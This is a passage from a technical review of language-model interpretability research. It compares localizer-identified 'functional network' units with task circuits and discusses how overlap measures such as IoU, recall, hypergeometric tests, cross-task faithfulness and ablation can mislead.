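The contrast between sentences and nonwords targets a whole ability, but a localizer can be as narrow as a circuit task. Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2026), in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, built one for each of the 67 grammatical phenomena in BLiMP, which provides 1,000 pairs of sentences per phenomenon, one grammatical and one not. They studied seven models of 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters, using the same kind of unit as AlKhamissi and colleagues. For each phenomenon, they selected the 1 percent of units whose activations were most reliably larger for the grammatical sentences.

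These sets are stable. When the researchers split the pairs for a phenomenon in half and identified units from each half separately, the two sets shared between 63 and 95 percent of their units, compared with 1 percent expected by chance. Removing a phenomenon's units lowered accuracy on new pairs by an average of 7.6 percentage points, compared with 1.7 for random units. The drop varied widely between models, from 20.9 points in Gemma 3 4B to 0.8 in DeepSeek 7B. DeepSeek's units respond to grammatical errors fairly consistently, but there is little sign that its judgments depend on those units.

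The most interesting result concerns which phenomena share units. Determiner-noun agreement ("this book", "these books"), subject-verb agreement and the agreement of words such as "herself" with what they refer to are separate categories in BLiMP, but their units overlap:

| Category | Overlap within the category | With other kinds of agreement | With other grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner and noun | 68.9% | 22.1% | 8.2% |
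| Subject and verb | 40.3% | 23.2% | 6.8% |
| Anaphor ("herself") | 23.1% | 15.3% | 5.7% |

Most other categories showed little such clustering. Phenomena involving quantifiers, for instance, shared about 2 percent of their selected units with each other, hardly more than chance. No unit in any model was among the top 1 percent for all 67 phenomena. These results count somewhat against the idea of a single set of grammar units inside a language network, but they fit the idea of an agreement network quite well.

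As a control, Kryvosheieva and colleagues made grammatical sentences odd by swapping a noun or verb for another of similar length and frequency, then localized the units that responded to the swap. These shared 13.3 percent of their units with the agreement sets. Because this is lower than the overlap between different kinds of agreement, they conclude that the agreement units mainly capture syntax. But for anaphors the difference is only two percentage points, and 13.3 percent is well above the overlap between agreement and the rest of grammar. Some of the shared units may therefore respond to any word that doesn't fit, whatever the reason.

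In Gemma, the only model tested in other languages, different kinds of agreement also share units in Russian and, less consistently, in Chinese. The overlap in agreement units was about 10 percent between English and Russian and 2 percent between English and Chinese. In a comparison of 57 languages, pairs with more similar syntax tended to share more units for subject-verb agreement (a rank correlation of 0.46).

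Agreement is also a standard task in circuit research, so these units are good candidates for comparison with a circuit, but the two are unlikely to match neatly. When Kryvosheieva and colleagues searched the outputs of attention and MLP modules separately, they found agreement units mostly in MLP outputs, and those for subject-verb and determiner-noun agreement mostly in the final layers. An agreement circuit must also include the attention heads that carry the subject's number to the verb. The researchers say circuit-level analyses are still necessary to establish how much the shared units matter.

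### Localizing mathematics and theory of mind

The mixed results for the other two networks could have come from small models or too few benchmarks. In *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025), Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues tested both explanations with 11 language models and 5 models that also process images, ranging from 3 to 90 billion parameters. They kept the earlier localizers but used three benchmarks for each ability. They set the top 1 percent of units to zero and compared the damage with that from zeroing 15 random sets of units and the 1 percent of units with the lowest t-values.

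The localizers did badly. Removing the top units did not consistently reduce accuracy significantly more than the controls did, and on the MATH benchmark, removing the bottom units did significantly more harm than removing the top ones. On all three social benchmarks, removing the units for hard arithmetic did more harm than removing the theory of mind units. The arithmetic units belong to the multiple demand network if units are grouped by what they respond to, but if units are grouped by the deficits their removal causes, the arithmetic units fit the theory of mind network better than the units the social localizer found.

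The result against the bottom units is easier to explain away than the failure against random units. Jamaa and colleagues describe the bottom units as the least activated, but a strongly negative t means that a unit's activation was higher in the control condition. For mathematics, the control condition was easy arithmetic, and units that respond to easy sums might well help with MATH. Their formula also compares signed activations, so a unit whose activation becomes strongly negative during hard sums would count as a bottom unit too.

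Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026), in *On Emergent Social World Models*, suspected that the theory of mind localizer had too little material. Ten stories per condition may be enough for a brain scan but too few for ranking a model's tens of thousands of units. They used GPT-5 to write 100 new items for each condition, 1,400 in all, based on earlier brain-imaging studies. Some of the items are closely matched. In one pair, both versions tell the same story, in which Nora offers Ben half of 20 euros, but a glitch records the offer as 1 euro and he rejects it. The target version asks what Ben believes about Nora's intentions, and the control version asks how much money he ends up with.

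The team tested whether models use the same units for theory of mind and for pragmatics, the ability to work out what a speaker intends beyond the literal words, as with irony. They built eight localizers from four sets of stories and applied them to 20 models. Some localizers used a stricter rule that scored each unit by its lowest t across every pairing of a target condition with a control condition. The researchers set the selected units, at most 1 percent of the model, to zero. For the control, they chose the units whose t was closest to zero, which avoids the problem with Jamaa's bottom units.

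Averaged over all models and localizers, removing the theory of mind units lowered performance on both theory of mind and pragmatics more than removing the unresponsive units did. Both differences were small but credible. Scores on two general language benchmarks showed no credible fall, but the estimates were very uncertain, so this is weak evidence that removing the units does not affect general language. The results also did not support the last prediction, that the ablation would harm pragmatics more than general language.

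The average also depended on a few localizers. The predicted advantage over unresponsive units appeared only for the localizers based on false beliefs and economic games, and it was marginal for one version of the false-belief localizer. It did not appear for the communicative-intent localizer, which should have been the most relevant to pragmatics, a result the researchers call puzzling. Removing the false-belief and economic-game units also had a similar effect on entity tracking, the ability to follow which object is where. Understanding a false-belief story requires this ability, so the localizer may partly be finding units that track objects rather than units that represent minds.

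### The outlier objection

Hanna and colleagues object more generally to this kind of evidence. Some neurons in a transformer have far larger activations than the rest, and Hanna and colleagues argue that a contrast between activations tends to select these outliers. They also argue that setting an outlier to zero changes the model's state so drastically that almost any behaviour suffers. If both claims are true, language performance would collapse after the ablation even if the selected neurons had no special role in language. Comparing them with random units would do little to rule this out, because a random set consists mostly of ordinary units.

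Whether a localizer selects outliers depends on how it compares activations. Ranking units by the raw difference between conditions would select them. The t-test divides the difference by the spread, so multiplying all of a unit's activations by 100 leaves its t unchanged. But an outlier can still get a high t if its activations are steady. A unit that averages 310 on sentences and 300 on nonwords, with a standard deviation of 10, gets the same t, about 11, as the earlier unit that averaged 3.0 and 2.0. Its activation is only about 3% higher on sentences than on nonwords, but setting it to zero removes a value of about 300 from the residual stream instead of 2 or 3.

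Kryvosheieva and colleagues ran a control that partly addresses this problem. They took only grammatical sentences, randomly labelled half of them "ungrammatical", and ran the localization separately on two halves of the data. If outliers ranked highest regardless of the contrast, both runs should have selected the same units. The two sets shared only 1.03 percent of their units, about what would be expected by chance. This rules out the simplest version of the objection, that size alone is enough for a unit to be selected. But random labels create no real difference for a steady outlier to respond to, so the control doesn't test what happens when the two conditions do differ.

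Their comparison across phenomena is better evidence. If every grammatical contrast selected the same few outliers, the sets for different phenomena would overlap heavily, and most of them don't. Gemma may be a partial exception. One of its units is in the top 1 percent for 52 of the 67 phenomena, and ablation impaired Gemma the most. We would expect this if a few very influential units were involved, but also if Gemma had a real all-purpose grammar unit. These results, however, concern pairs of sentences that differ in grammar. Sentences and nonwords differ in many more ways, including how familiar their tokens are, so an outlier has more differences to respond to.

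AlKhamissi's own controls give some support to the claim about zeroing. Ablating a random 0.5 percent of Gemma 2B's units lowered its score by less than a point on average, but ablating a random 1 percent lowered it by more than nine. In Qwen2.5 3B, ablating a random 1 percent lowered accuracy on MATH from 49 to 39 percent, as much as ablating the multiple demand units did. Some models evidently contain units that matter for many tasks, and a random sample sometimes includes them.

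The obvious remedy is to replace a unit's activation with an average instead of zero. Kryvosheieva and colleagues tried this and found a drop of 7.9 points for the selected units and 5.8 for random ones. The gap was therefore about 2 points, down from about 6 with zeroing. The test is less useful than it seems, though, because they describe a single mean taken over all units in all layers, not a separate mean for each unit. In five of the seven models this mean was almost exactly zero, so the "mean ablation" was practically the same as setting the units to zero. An outlier that normally sits near 300 would change by about 300 under either method.

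A fairer test would set each unit to its own average, or to its value on another input as circuit studies do, and would compare the language units with other units of similar size. Without such a test, the best reply to the objection is evidence that the damage is selective, since removing outliers that every task depends on should harm every task. The theory of mind results of Tsvilodub and colleagues provide some evidence of selectivity, because general language showed no credible fall, but the failed comparison between pragmatics and general language leaves this uncertain. Kryvosheieva's ablation test doesn't show whether the damage was selective, because it measured each phenomenon only after removing that phenomenon's own units.

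Selective damage is especially hard to demonstrate for the language network. In people with global aphasia, other abilities survive the loss of this network, which shows that it served language in particular. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that their models don't allow this comparison. Every task reaches a language model as text, so a model that has lost its language units can't process the question, even if its other abilities survive. Removing a true language network would produce that result, but so would removing a few outlier units that the model can't work without.

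## How overlap is measured

Circuit analysis and localizers both produce a set of units, so researchers can compare two results by counting the units they share. The count means little by itself because it depends on how large the sets are and how many units the model has. Researchers therefore turn it into a ratio, or test directly whether one task's units matter for another task.

### Counting shared units

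The usual ratio is intersection over union (IoU), also called the Jaccard index:

IoU(A, B) = (units in both A and B) / (units in A, in B or in both)

It is 0 for sets with nothing in common and 1 for identical sets. In an invented example, the agreement circuit has 100 edges, the circuit for a reasoning task has 400, and 80 edges belong to both. Together the circuits contain 100 + 400 − 80 = 420 different edges, so the IoU is 80/420, or 0.19. That looks like a slight overlap, yet the reasoning circuit contains most of the agreement circuit. Recall makes this visible because it has a direction:

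recall of A by B = (units in both A and B) / (units in A)

The reasoning circuit recalls 80/100 = 0.80 of the agreement circuit, while the agreement circuit recalls only 80/400 = 0.20 of the reasoning circuit.

The IoU is low here largely because the circuits differ in size. Even if all 100 agreement edges lay inside the reasoning circuit, the IoU would be only 100/400 = 0.25. IoU is therefore a poor test of nesting, because a circuit wholly inside a functional network ten times its size has an IoU of only 0.1 with it. Recall tests nesting better, but it favours large sets, and the whole model has perfect recall of every circuit. When Hanna and colleagues computed recall between their circuits, the pattern mostly reflected circuit size.

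If two sets are the same size, recall is the same in both directions, and a recall of r corresponds to an IoU of r / (2 − r). Kryvosheieva and colleagues report the overlaps between grammatical phenomena as a share of the selected units, which is recall. Their 68.9 percent for determiner-noun agreement corresponds to an IoU of about 0.53, and their 23.1 percent for anaphors to about 0.13.

Neither measure weights units by importance, so an edge that is essential to the task counts the same as one that barely made the cutoff.

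### What chance would produce

Two sets picked at random will usually share some units. If a model has N units and each set holds a share p of them, a unit has a probability of p² of landing in both. The expected number of shared units is p²N, and the expected number in either set is 2pN − p²N. Dividing one by the other gives the approximate chance level:

expected IoU ≈ p² / (2p − p²) = p / (2 − p)

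N cancels out, so what counts is the share of the model that each set takes up:

| Share of units in each set | Expected IoU | Where sets of about this size occur |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.0005 | Hidden MLP neurons in Han and colleagues |
| 1% | 0.005 | Localizer units in Kryvosheieva and colleagues |
| 2% | 0.01 | Edge circuits in Hanna and colleagues |
| 25% | 0.14 | Component circuits in Hanna and colleagues |

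The same IoU can therefore be far above what chance would produce or close to it. Suppose the invented circuits of 100 and 400 edges come from GPT-2 small, which has 32,491 edges. They would share about 1.2 edges by chance, so 80 is far more than expected. Suppose instead that two circuits each contain 39 of the model's 156 attention heads and MLP blocks, a quarter of the total. If they share 12 components, their IoU is 0.18, nearly the same as before, but they would share about 10 by chance.

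To decide whether an overlap is larger than chance, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov used the hypergeometric test, which treats one circuit as a random draw from all the model's edges. If the model has N edges, one circuit has n and the other has K, then

P(exactly k shared) = C(K, k) · C(N − K, n − k) / C(N, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. Adding up the probabilities for k and every larger value gives the chance of an overlap at least that large. With a mean of 1.2 shared edges, as in the example, five are enough for a probability below 0.01. The IoU would then be 5/495, or about 0.01. A significant result can thus go with an overlap that hardly anyone would call a shared mechanism.

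The test also has a weak baseline, since real circuits are not uniform random draws of edges. A circuit has to connect the input to the output, and some edges, such as the edge from the input to the first MLP block in GPT-2 small, are useful for almost any task. Circuits for two unrelated tasks will share these edges, so their overlap will easily exceed the random baseline. Hanna and colleagues acknowledge that significance depends on how random circuits are modeled. With uniform draws, nearly all the overlaps in their study were significant, including those between tasks with no obvious connection.

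They also removed the network of MLP blocks common to all their circuits. The circuits shrank to half their size or less, but the median IoU fell only from 0.11 to 0.10. If every removed edge had belonged to every circuit, any two circuits would have shared at least half their edges, and their IoU before the removal would have been at least 0.33, well above the median of 0.11. The removed network therefore probably included connections between MLP blocks that only some of the circuits used. If so, the result shows that some overlap remains without those connections, but not how much two circuits would share merely because both have to process text.

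A stronger baseline would put meaningless data through the whole selection procedure. Kryvosheieva and colleagues did this for localizers by randomly relabelling grammatical sentences. An equivalent for circuits might score edges by how much they favour one irrelevant word over another, then build circuits from those scores in the usual way. These baseline circuits would contain the edges that any circuit needs, so overlap above their level would be more informative about the tasks.

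### Running a task on another task's circuit

Cross-task faithfulness replaces counting with an experiment. To see whether the circuit for task B can do task A, researchers run A's clean prompts and corrupt every edge outside B's circuit. They then calculate faithfulness as usual:

F(A, B) = (m_A(C_B) − m_A,0) / (m_A − m_A,0)

Here m_A(C_B) is the score on task A with only B's circuit intact, while m_A and m_A,0 are the whole model's scores on A's clean and corrupted prompts. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, stress that only the list of edges comes from task B, and that all the activations, clean and corrupted, come from prompts for task A.

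Studies calculate this ratio in slightly different ways. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov use the scores for the task as a whole, while Kisako and colleagues' formula averages the ratios for individual pairs of prompts. The second method is more sensitive to pairs that the model hardly distinguishes. Suppose the gap between clean and corrupted scores is 6.0 for one pair and 0.1 for another, and the circuit recovers 3.0 and 0.3. The ratios are 0.5 and 3.0, which average 1.75. Dividing the total recovered by the total gap gives 0.54.

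Some studies then divide F(A, B) by F(A, A), the score of task A's own circuit. This is harmless if that circuit scores at least 0.85, but a circuit of fixed size can score much lower. If B's circuit scores 0.30 on task A and A's own circuit scores 0.40, the normalized score is 0.75, which looks like successful transfer even though neither circuit does the task well. Kisako and colleagues warn about this and recommend checking the unnormalized scores.

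Circuit size affects this measure too. A fixed-size circuit for an easy task includes edges that the task doesn't need, and these may help with other tasks. Kisako and colleagues suspect this happened with their circuits for converting sums between symbols and words. Those circuits did worse on other tasks when the researchers instead used the smallest circuit with a faithfulness above 0.85.

A high score is good evidence that B's circuit is sufficient for task A, but not that it contains everything the model uses for that task, since it may be missing edges that work against the right answer. A low score is harder to interpret, since B's circuit may contain nearly all of A's and still fail because it lacks one essential edge.

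### Removing one task's units from another

In cross-task ablation, researchers disable the units found for a source task, leave the rest of the model intact and measure how much performance on a target task drops. Han and colleagues did this for all 2,070 ordered pairs of their 46 tasks. They took the 0.1 percent of hidden MLP neurons with the highest scores for the source task and replaced those neurons' activations with their activations on an alternative version of each problem, which serves as a corrupted prompt.

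The damage from ablating another task's units is easiest to interpret next to the damage from ablating the target task's own units. Suppose a model gets 90 percent of agreement questions right, 50 percent after losing its agreement neurons and 85 percent after losing its arithmetic neurons. The drops are 40 and 5 points, and the 35-point difference is the specificity of the effect. Without the 40-point drop for comparison, a reader couldn't tell whether the 5-point drop was small because the tasks use different neurons or because this kind of ablation never does much damage.

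Cross-task ablation tests whether units are necessary, while cross-task faithfulness tests whether they are sufficient, and the two can give opposite results. If task A depends on a chain of two edges and task B's circuit contains only one of them, cross-task faithfulness is 0 because the other edge is corrupted, but ablating B's circuit breaks the chain and destroys performance on A. If A instead has two alternative routes of one edge each and B's circuit contains one of them, cross-task faithfulness is 1, and ablation does no harm because the other route still works. B's circuit contains half of A's edges in both cases, so the overlap measures don't distinguish them.

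The choice of replacement values also limits what ablation can detect. If a neuron has the same activation on both versions of a problem, swapping one value for the other changes nothing, however much the model depends on that neuron. Setting the neuron to zero would reveal its importance but could introduce an artifact. Han and colleagues report similar results with zero and mean ablation, so their pattern is less likely to depend on this choice.

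Accuracy is also a coarse measure. If ablation reduces the logit difference between the right and wrong answers from 4.0 to 0.5, the model still answers correctly, so accuracy doesn't change. Cross-task faithfulness would reflect this drop because it is calculated from the logit difference.

### How well overlap predicts faithfulness

Counting shared units takes much less compute than running every circuit on every task, so it would be useful if the count predicted how well each circuit does the other tasks. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov tested this in 2024 on GPT-2 small. For each task, they took the smallest circuit they had found with a faithfulness of at least 0.85. They then compared the circuits' IoU, for components and for edges, with their performance on each other's tasks.

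The researchers began with six tasks, but the circuits for these tasks might not have worked on any task but their own, which would have left no successes to predict. So they added three tasks that they expected to share mechanisms with the original ones. Two were variants of Greater-Than, in which the model completes "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a number above 41. One variant used prices instead of years, and the other used a sequence of numbers. The third reversed an existing task, so the model had to name a country's capital rather than the country a capital belongs to.

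Overlap correlated strongly with cross-task faithfulness, at 0.86 for components and 0.83 for edges. A linear fit on component overlap explained 74 percent of the variation in faithfulness, and adding edge overlap didn't improve the prediction.

Those figures are weaker evidence for simply counting than they appear. Most pairs of tasks had almost no cross-task faithfulness, while variants of the same task had a lot, and two such groups produce a high correlation even if overlap doesn't predict faithfulness for pairs with intermediate overlap. The correlation also comes from only nine circuits, each of which appears in many pairs, so the pairs are not independent observations.

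The prediction fails in intermediate cases. The circuits for naming a capital's country and for naming a word's category had a component IoU of 0.58. The category circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on the capital task, but the capital circuit had a faithfulness of only 0.2 on the category task. IoU alone cannot predict both results, since it is the same in both directions. The circuits for the price and sequence versions of Greater-Than had a similar IoU of 0.64, but each worked well on the other's task.

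Recall, which depends on which circuit is used as the reference, only partly solved the problem. It reflected that the category circuit was much larger than the others and covered many of them, but it also made pairs such as Greater-Than and the category task look more similar than their cross-task faithfulness suggested. Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov concluded that very low and very high overlap are informative, while moderate overlap is little help in predicting whether one circuit can do another's task.

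High overlap with another circuit for the same task doesn't guarantee that a circuit is faithful. For indirect object identification, the smallest EAP circuit containing at least 90 percent of the hand-built circuit's components had a faithfulness of 0. The equivalent circuit for Greater-Than reached 51 percent. For agreement, at around 250 edges, the EAP circuit overlapped more with the activation-patching circuit than the EAP-IG circuit did, but was much less faithful. This was probably because the EAP circuit lacked the edge from the input to the first MLP block.

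One remedy would be to weight each unit by its importance. Hanna and colleagues tried weighted measures in pilot experiments for their 2026 study, including the total difference between two tasks' edge scores, but all the circuits looked very similar. They attribute this to the scores. Weighted measures depend on accurate estimates of the size of each edge's effect, and EAP and EAP-IG are better at ranking edges than at estimating those sizes.

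### When the units do not match

All these measures require both sets to contain the same kind of unit, but circuits and functional networks are usually made of different kinds. A circuit may consist of edges or hidden MLP neurons, while localizers for functional networks often select dimensions of a layer's output, so a researcher has to convert one kind of unit into the other before measuring overlap.

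The simplest conversion is from edges to components, where a component counts as part of the circuit if at least one of its edges does. This loses the information about where the component's output goes. If one task uses a head's connection to a component in layer 8 and another uses the same head's connection to layer 11, the two tasks share a head but no edge. The effect appears in the 2024 data, where most pairs of tasks had an edge IoU between 0.05 and 0.15, while the component IoU was never below about 0.25. Converting from components to edges adds connections that the task may not use.

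Components are much harder to match with a localizer's units, because each dimension of a layer's output mixes the contributions of many components. In GPT-2 small, where each layer has 12 attention heads and an MLP block, each dimension after layer 6 combines the outputs of 78 components with the original input. Converting components into dimensions doesn't solve the problem, because each component can write to all 768 dimensions, so every component in a layer would correspond to the same set of units.

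Hanna and colleagues use "neuron" to mean a single dimension of one component's output. These neurons seem closer to a localizer's units, since both have a dimension number. But a component's output stays in the running total, so a single neuron in layer 3 contributes to the same dimension after every layer from 3 to 12, which makes ten localizer units. Researchers can count all ten, but that turns a small circuit into a large set and raises the overlap expected by chance. Counting only the unit after layer 3 would miss the overlap with a localizer that finds the same signal in a later layer.

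Han and colleagues study hidden MLP neurons, which do not correspond one-to-one to the dimensions of a layer's output. The MLP block multiplies each neuron's activation by a list of weights, one for each output dimension, and adds the results to the layer's output. If the activation is 2 and the first three weights are 0.9, −0.8 and 0.1, the neuron adds 1.8 to the first dimension, −1.6 to the second and 0.2 to the third. Assigning the neuron only to the first dimension, where its effect is largest, would ignore an effect almost as large on the second. Converting from a dimension to hidden neurons also leaves out whatever the attention heads contributed to that dimension.

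Even if the units match, the two methods differ in which token positions they cover. The localizers used by AlKhamissi's and Kryvosheieva's teams measured activations only at the last token of each string, while an edge in a circuit is included at every position. The edge might have its effect at "keys", several words before the end of the prompt, and not show up in the localizer's measurement.

Avoiding conversion altogether would be better. Han and colleagues point out that attribution patching, the method behind their neuron scores, works at several levels of detail. A researcher could use it to score the dimensions of each layer's output for a task such as agreement, then compare the top 1 percent with the top 1 percent from a localizer. The two sets would have the same units and size, and the overlap expected by chance would be known. However, the first set would be a list of high-scoring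 dimensions rather than a circuit, and the researcher would still need to test whether those dimensions are sufficient for the task.

### Location or mechanism

Hanna and colleagues argue that similarity of mechanism depends both on which units two tasks share and on whether those units matter equally to both tasks. Cross-task faithfulness reflects this, because including a unit raises the score more when the unit contributes more to the target task. Kisako and colleagues make the related point that tasks with few edges in common can still share their most important ones, if a few heavily used edges support several tasks.

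The argument for raw overlap starts from the comparison with the brain. Hanna and colleagues concede that overlap is closer to what imaging studies do, which is to locate the regions involved in two functions and check whether they are the same. The claim that the brain has a language network is partly a claim about location, so a test of whether circuits and networks coincide has to consider location too. If the circuits for two grammatical tasks can perform each other's tasks but consist mostly of different edges, a researcher looking for one language region in the model hasn't found it.

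The case for the brain's language network has always rested on more than imaging. It includes findings on global aphasia, which come from brain damage and so are much closer to cross-task ablation than to overlap. Hanna and colleagues compare cross-task faithfulness to a different kind of human evidence, experiments in which people do two tasks at once and do worse if both draw on the same resources. The parallel is loose, because those experiments measure interference between tasks, not whether the resources for one would be enough for the other.

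A model that resembled the brain in this respect should therefore use overlapping units for tasks of the same kind, and removing those units should selectively impair those tasks. Han and colleagues measured overlap and the effects of ablation, while Hanna's and Kisako's teams measured overlap and cross-task faithfulness. Disagreements between these studies may reflect differences in the models or in the properties tested.

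## Why overlap can mislead

Two circuits can overlap heavily without sharing a mechanism, or share a mechanism with little overlap, even if the shared units are counted correctly and the overlap far exceeds chance. Two tasks may share units only because the model needs those units for everything it does, and two circuits may share few units because the search happened to pick different subgraphs that do the same work. Misreading either case would distort the comparison with functional networks, since overlap among circuits for language tasks looks like evidence for a language network and a lack of overlap looks like evidence against one.

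### Units that every task shares

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested whether a task's circuit is specific to that task. They used six tasks: two-digit addition, Boolean expressions such as "true and (false or true)", IOI, multiple-choice questions about colours, and the easy and hard ARC science questions. The five models were from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families and had 2.6 to 4.0 billion parameters.

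The researchers scored every unit on each of 1,000 prompts per task and kept the top 10 percent as that prompt's circuit. The task's circuit was the set of units that appeared in at least half of the 1,000 prompt circuits. These circuits are lists of high-scoring units. The researchers tested them by removing those units from the model, not by running the circuits alone.

They did all this for whole components and for hidden MLP neurons, with two scoring methods. One was EAP-IG. The other, relevance patching (RelP), also starts from the difference between a unit's clean and corrupted activations, but it replaces the ordinary gradient with a signal that travels back through the model under modified rules. The table gives three results for each combination:

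- Reuse is the share of a prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit.
- Necessity is the extra accuracy lost by removing the circuit instead of random units of the same types, as a fraction of the original accuracy.
- The specificity gap is a circuit's specificity in points of accuracy, averaged over comparisons with the other five tasks' circuits.

| Circuit | Reuse (median) | Necessity | Specificity gap, zero ablation | Specificity gap, mean ablation |
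|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 | 0.7 points | 1.6 points |
| Components, RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 | 5.4 points | 6.9 points |
| Hidden MLP neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 | 29.4 points | 36.1 points |
| Hidden MLP neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 | 26.8 points | 30.7 points |

The component circuits from EAP-IG meet the usual standards. Most of the same components appear across prompts, and removing them substantially hurts the model's performance. But removing another task's circuit hurts performance almost as much, so these circuits reveal little about how the model does addition in particular.

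In Gemma 2 2B, for example, 26 of the 234 components are MLP blocks, and a circuit of 10 percent contains about 24 components. Nearly all the components EAP-IG selected were MLP blocks. Any two sets of 23 blocks chosen from 26 share at least 20, so their IoU is at least 0.77 whatever the tasks are. In the Gemma models, the circuits for Boolean expressions and IOI were identical, but that doesn't mean the models use logic to work out who received a gift.

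In Gemma, the ablation test also can't show whether some MLP blocks matter more for addition than for IOI, because zeroing nearly all of them would probably ruin any task. There is no proper random control either, because hardly any MLP blocks remain outside the circuit. However, the lack of specificity isn't limited to Gemma. The specificity gap was also close to zero in the Llama and Qwen models, whose EAP-IG circuits contain more attention heads than MLP blocks on most tasks.

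Li and Subramani also looked for specialized components among those that two circuits do not share. For this test, they split each pair of circuits into shared and exclusive components, counting only components that appeared on every prompt. Removing the shared components usually did the most harm. Removing the exclusive ones generally hurt other tasks at least as much as their own. Addition was the exception, since removing its exclusive components reduced accuracy by 95 percent on addition and 25 percent on the other tasks. Some task-specific mechanisms may therefore be visible even at the level of whole components, but a high overall IoU would hide them.

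In Llama-3.2 3B, all six circuits shared 17 components. Fourteen were MLP blocks, much like the MLP connections shared by all tasks in Hanna and colleagues' study. The other three were attention heads. One sent about three quarters of its attention to the marker at the start of the text, which suggests that it was mostly idle. Another attended to the digits in addition problems, the truth values in Boolean expressions and the names in IOI. A researcher studying only IOI could easily have described it as a head that finds names.

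### What changes with smaller units

For hidden MLP neurons, by contrast, removing a task's own neurons did much more damage than removing another task's, and circuits for different tasks hardly overlapped, except for the two sets of science questions (IoU of 0.35 to 0.56). Researchers using the same prompts could therefore conclude that a model is modular if they study neurons, or that it is not if they study components.

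Even within the same task, neurons that matter for one prompt usually don't matter for the next. In Gemma 2 2B, a single prompt's circuit contained about 24,000 neurons, while the average task circuit, made up of neurons that recur across prompts, contained about 2,200. Low overlap between tasks is less surprising when prompts for the same task share so little. The ablation results still show that the recurring neurons matter to their own tasks, except for IOI, where removing them left accuracy unchanged. The specificity gap also depends on how many neurons the researchers keep for each prompt. Under EAP-IG, it fell from 29.4 to 18.1 points when they kept the top 30 percent instead of the top 10 percent.

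Li and Subramani tested whether sparse features, which are meant to separate the different signals that share a neuron, solve the problem. They used 425,984 features of the residual stream in Gemma 2 2B. At the same settings, the average specificity gap was 28.3 percent of baseline accuracy for features and 29.7 percent for neurons. Average reuse was somewhat higher for features, at 17.3 percent compared with 9.4 percent for neurons, but most of the difference came from the addition task. For components, reuse was at least 91 percent on every task. The main advantage of features was smaller circuits, since the average feature circuit had 226 units and was about as necessary and specific as a neuron circuit ten times its size.

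The features that recur across IOI prompts may not be the ones that determine the answer. Removing the 256 features that appeared on at least half of the prompts left the model's accuracy at 100 percent, but removing each prompt's own top features made the correct name far less probable. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared features encode the sentence template, while the features that select the name vary between prompts. If they are right, a circuit made of the most consistent units can leave out the computation it was meant to explain.

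This result comes from one model, and the features do not capture everything in it. Depending on the layer, they left between 6 and 53 percent of the variance in the residual stream unexplained. The researchers held this remainder fixed when they ablated features, so no ablation would have removed a mechanism contained in it.

### When the method matters more than the task

Li and Subramani also compared the circuits that EAP-IG and RelP produced for the same task. The average IoU between them was only 0.23 for components and 0.16 for neurons. EAP-IG's component circuits for two different tasks had an average IoU of 0.56. So an EAP-IG circuit and a RelP circuit for addition would probably look less alike than EAP-IG circuits for addition and IOI.

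The methods tend to select different kinds of components. EAP-IG selected far more MLP blocks in the Gemma models, and a larger share of its components came from early layers. The direction of the test may also matter. Li and Subramani's version of RelP estimates the effect of restoring clean activations in a corrupted run, and the work on logical gates in GPT-2 small found that restoring and corrupting activations can identify different units.

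Researchers should therefore use the same method for every task they compare, but this introduces its own bias. If the method tends to score the same MLP blocks highly on any prompt, all its circuits will share those blocks. So the 0.56 may partly reflect EAP-IG's bias toward certain blocks rather than what the tasks have in common.

### Different edges, the same work

The opposite mistake is to infer different mechanisms from low overlap. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this inference by keeping the task the same and changing only how common the words were. Each prompt contained five unrelated words, a sixth word, ten more words and then the first five again. The model had to produce the sixth word next.

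The researchers used five Pythia models with between 70 million and 1.4 billion parameters. Pythia's training data is public, so they could count how often each word occurred in it. They made four sets of words of different frequency, matched for length, and a fifth set that mixed them in natural proportions. For each model and word set, they drew three fresh samples of prompts and found a circuit for each sample, which gave 75 circuits. Their method, ACDC, starts with the whole graph and removes an edge if corrupting it changes the model's output by less than a threshold.

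In Pythia-1.4B, circuits for different word-frequency bands had an average IoU of 0.37. Circuits for the rarest words contained 3.2 percent of the model's edges, compared with 2.5 percent for the most common words. Taken alone, these differences might suggest that the model has separate mechanisms for copying rare and common words.

But circuits from separate samples of the same band had an average IoU of only 0.39. Word frequency affected which edges ACDC kept, but changing the sample of prompts had nearly as much effect as changing the band. The circuits also worked on one another's prompts. In the four larger models, they averaged 88 to 96 percent accuracy on their own condition and 86 to 95 percent on the others.

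Bayat Makou and colleagues summarize this with a measure they call transfer efficiency. They start with the edges common to all five conditions, add the other edges from one condition's circuit, and divide the average accuracy gain on the other conditions by the gain on that circuit's own condition. In Pythia-1.4B, accuracy rose by 0.756 on the circuit's own condition and by an average of 0.733 on the others, an efficiency of 97 percent. The smallest model had the lowest efficiency, at 81 percent.

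These figures are less striking than the researchers' description suggests. The researchers describe the added edges as specific to one condition, but the gain equals the whole difference between the common core and the full circuit. They also report elsewhere that edges found in only one condition add almost nothing. The test therefore seems to have added every edge outside the core, including many that two, three or four conditions share. This is good evidence that whole circuits transfer, but not that the edges unique to one condition help in every condition.

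In Pythia-1.4B, the shared core, meaning the edges present in all five conditions, recovered only 14 percent of the circuit's accuracy. Adding edges present in three or four conditions closed at least 99 percent of the remaining gap in every model above 70 million parameters. The circuits therefore share much that a strict intersection misses. If a step has several possible routes and each extraction keeps only some of them, few edges will appear in every circuit, even though most circuits contain most of what the task needs.

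Other checks mostly support the same conclusion:

- EAP-IG circuits for the same conditions shared only some of their edges with the ACDC circuits (IoU of 0.28 to 0.60). They did at most 4.6 points better on their own condition than on the others. But they needed 1.5 to 5 times as many edges as ACDC to recover half of the model's accuracy.
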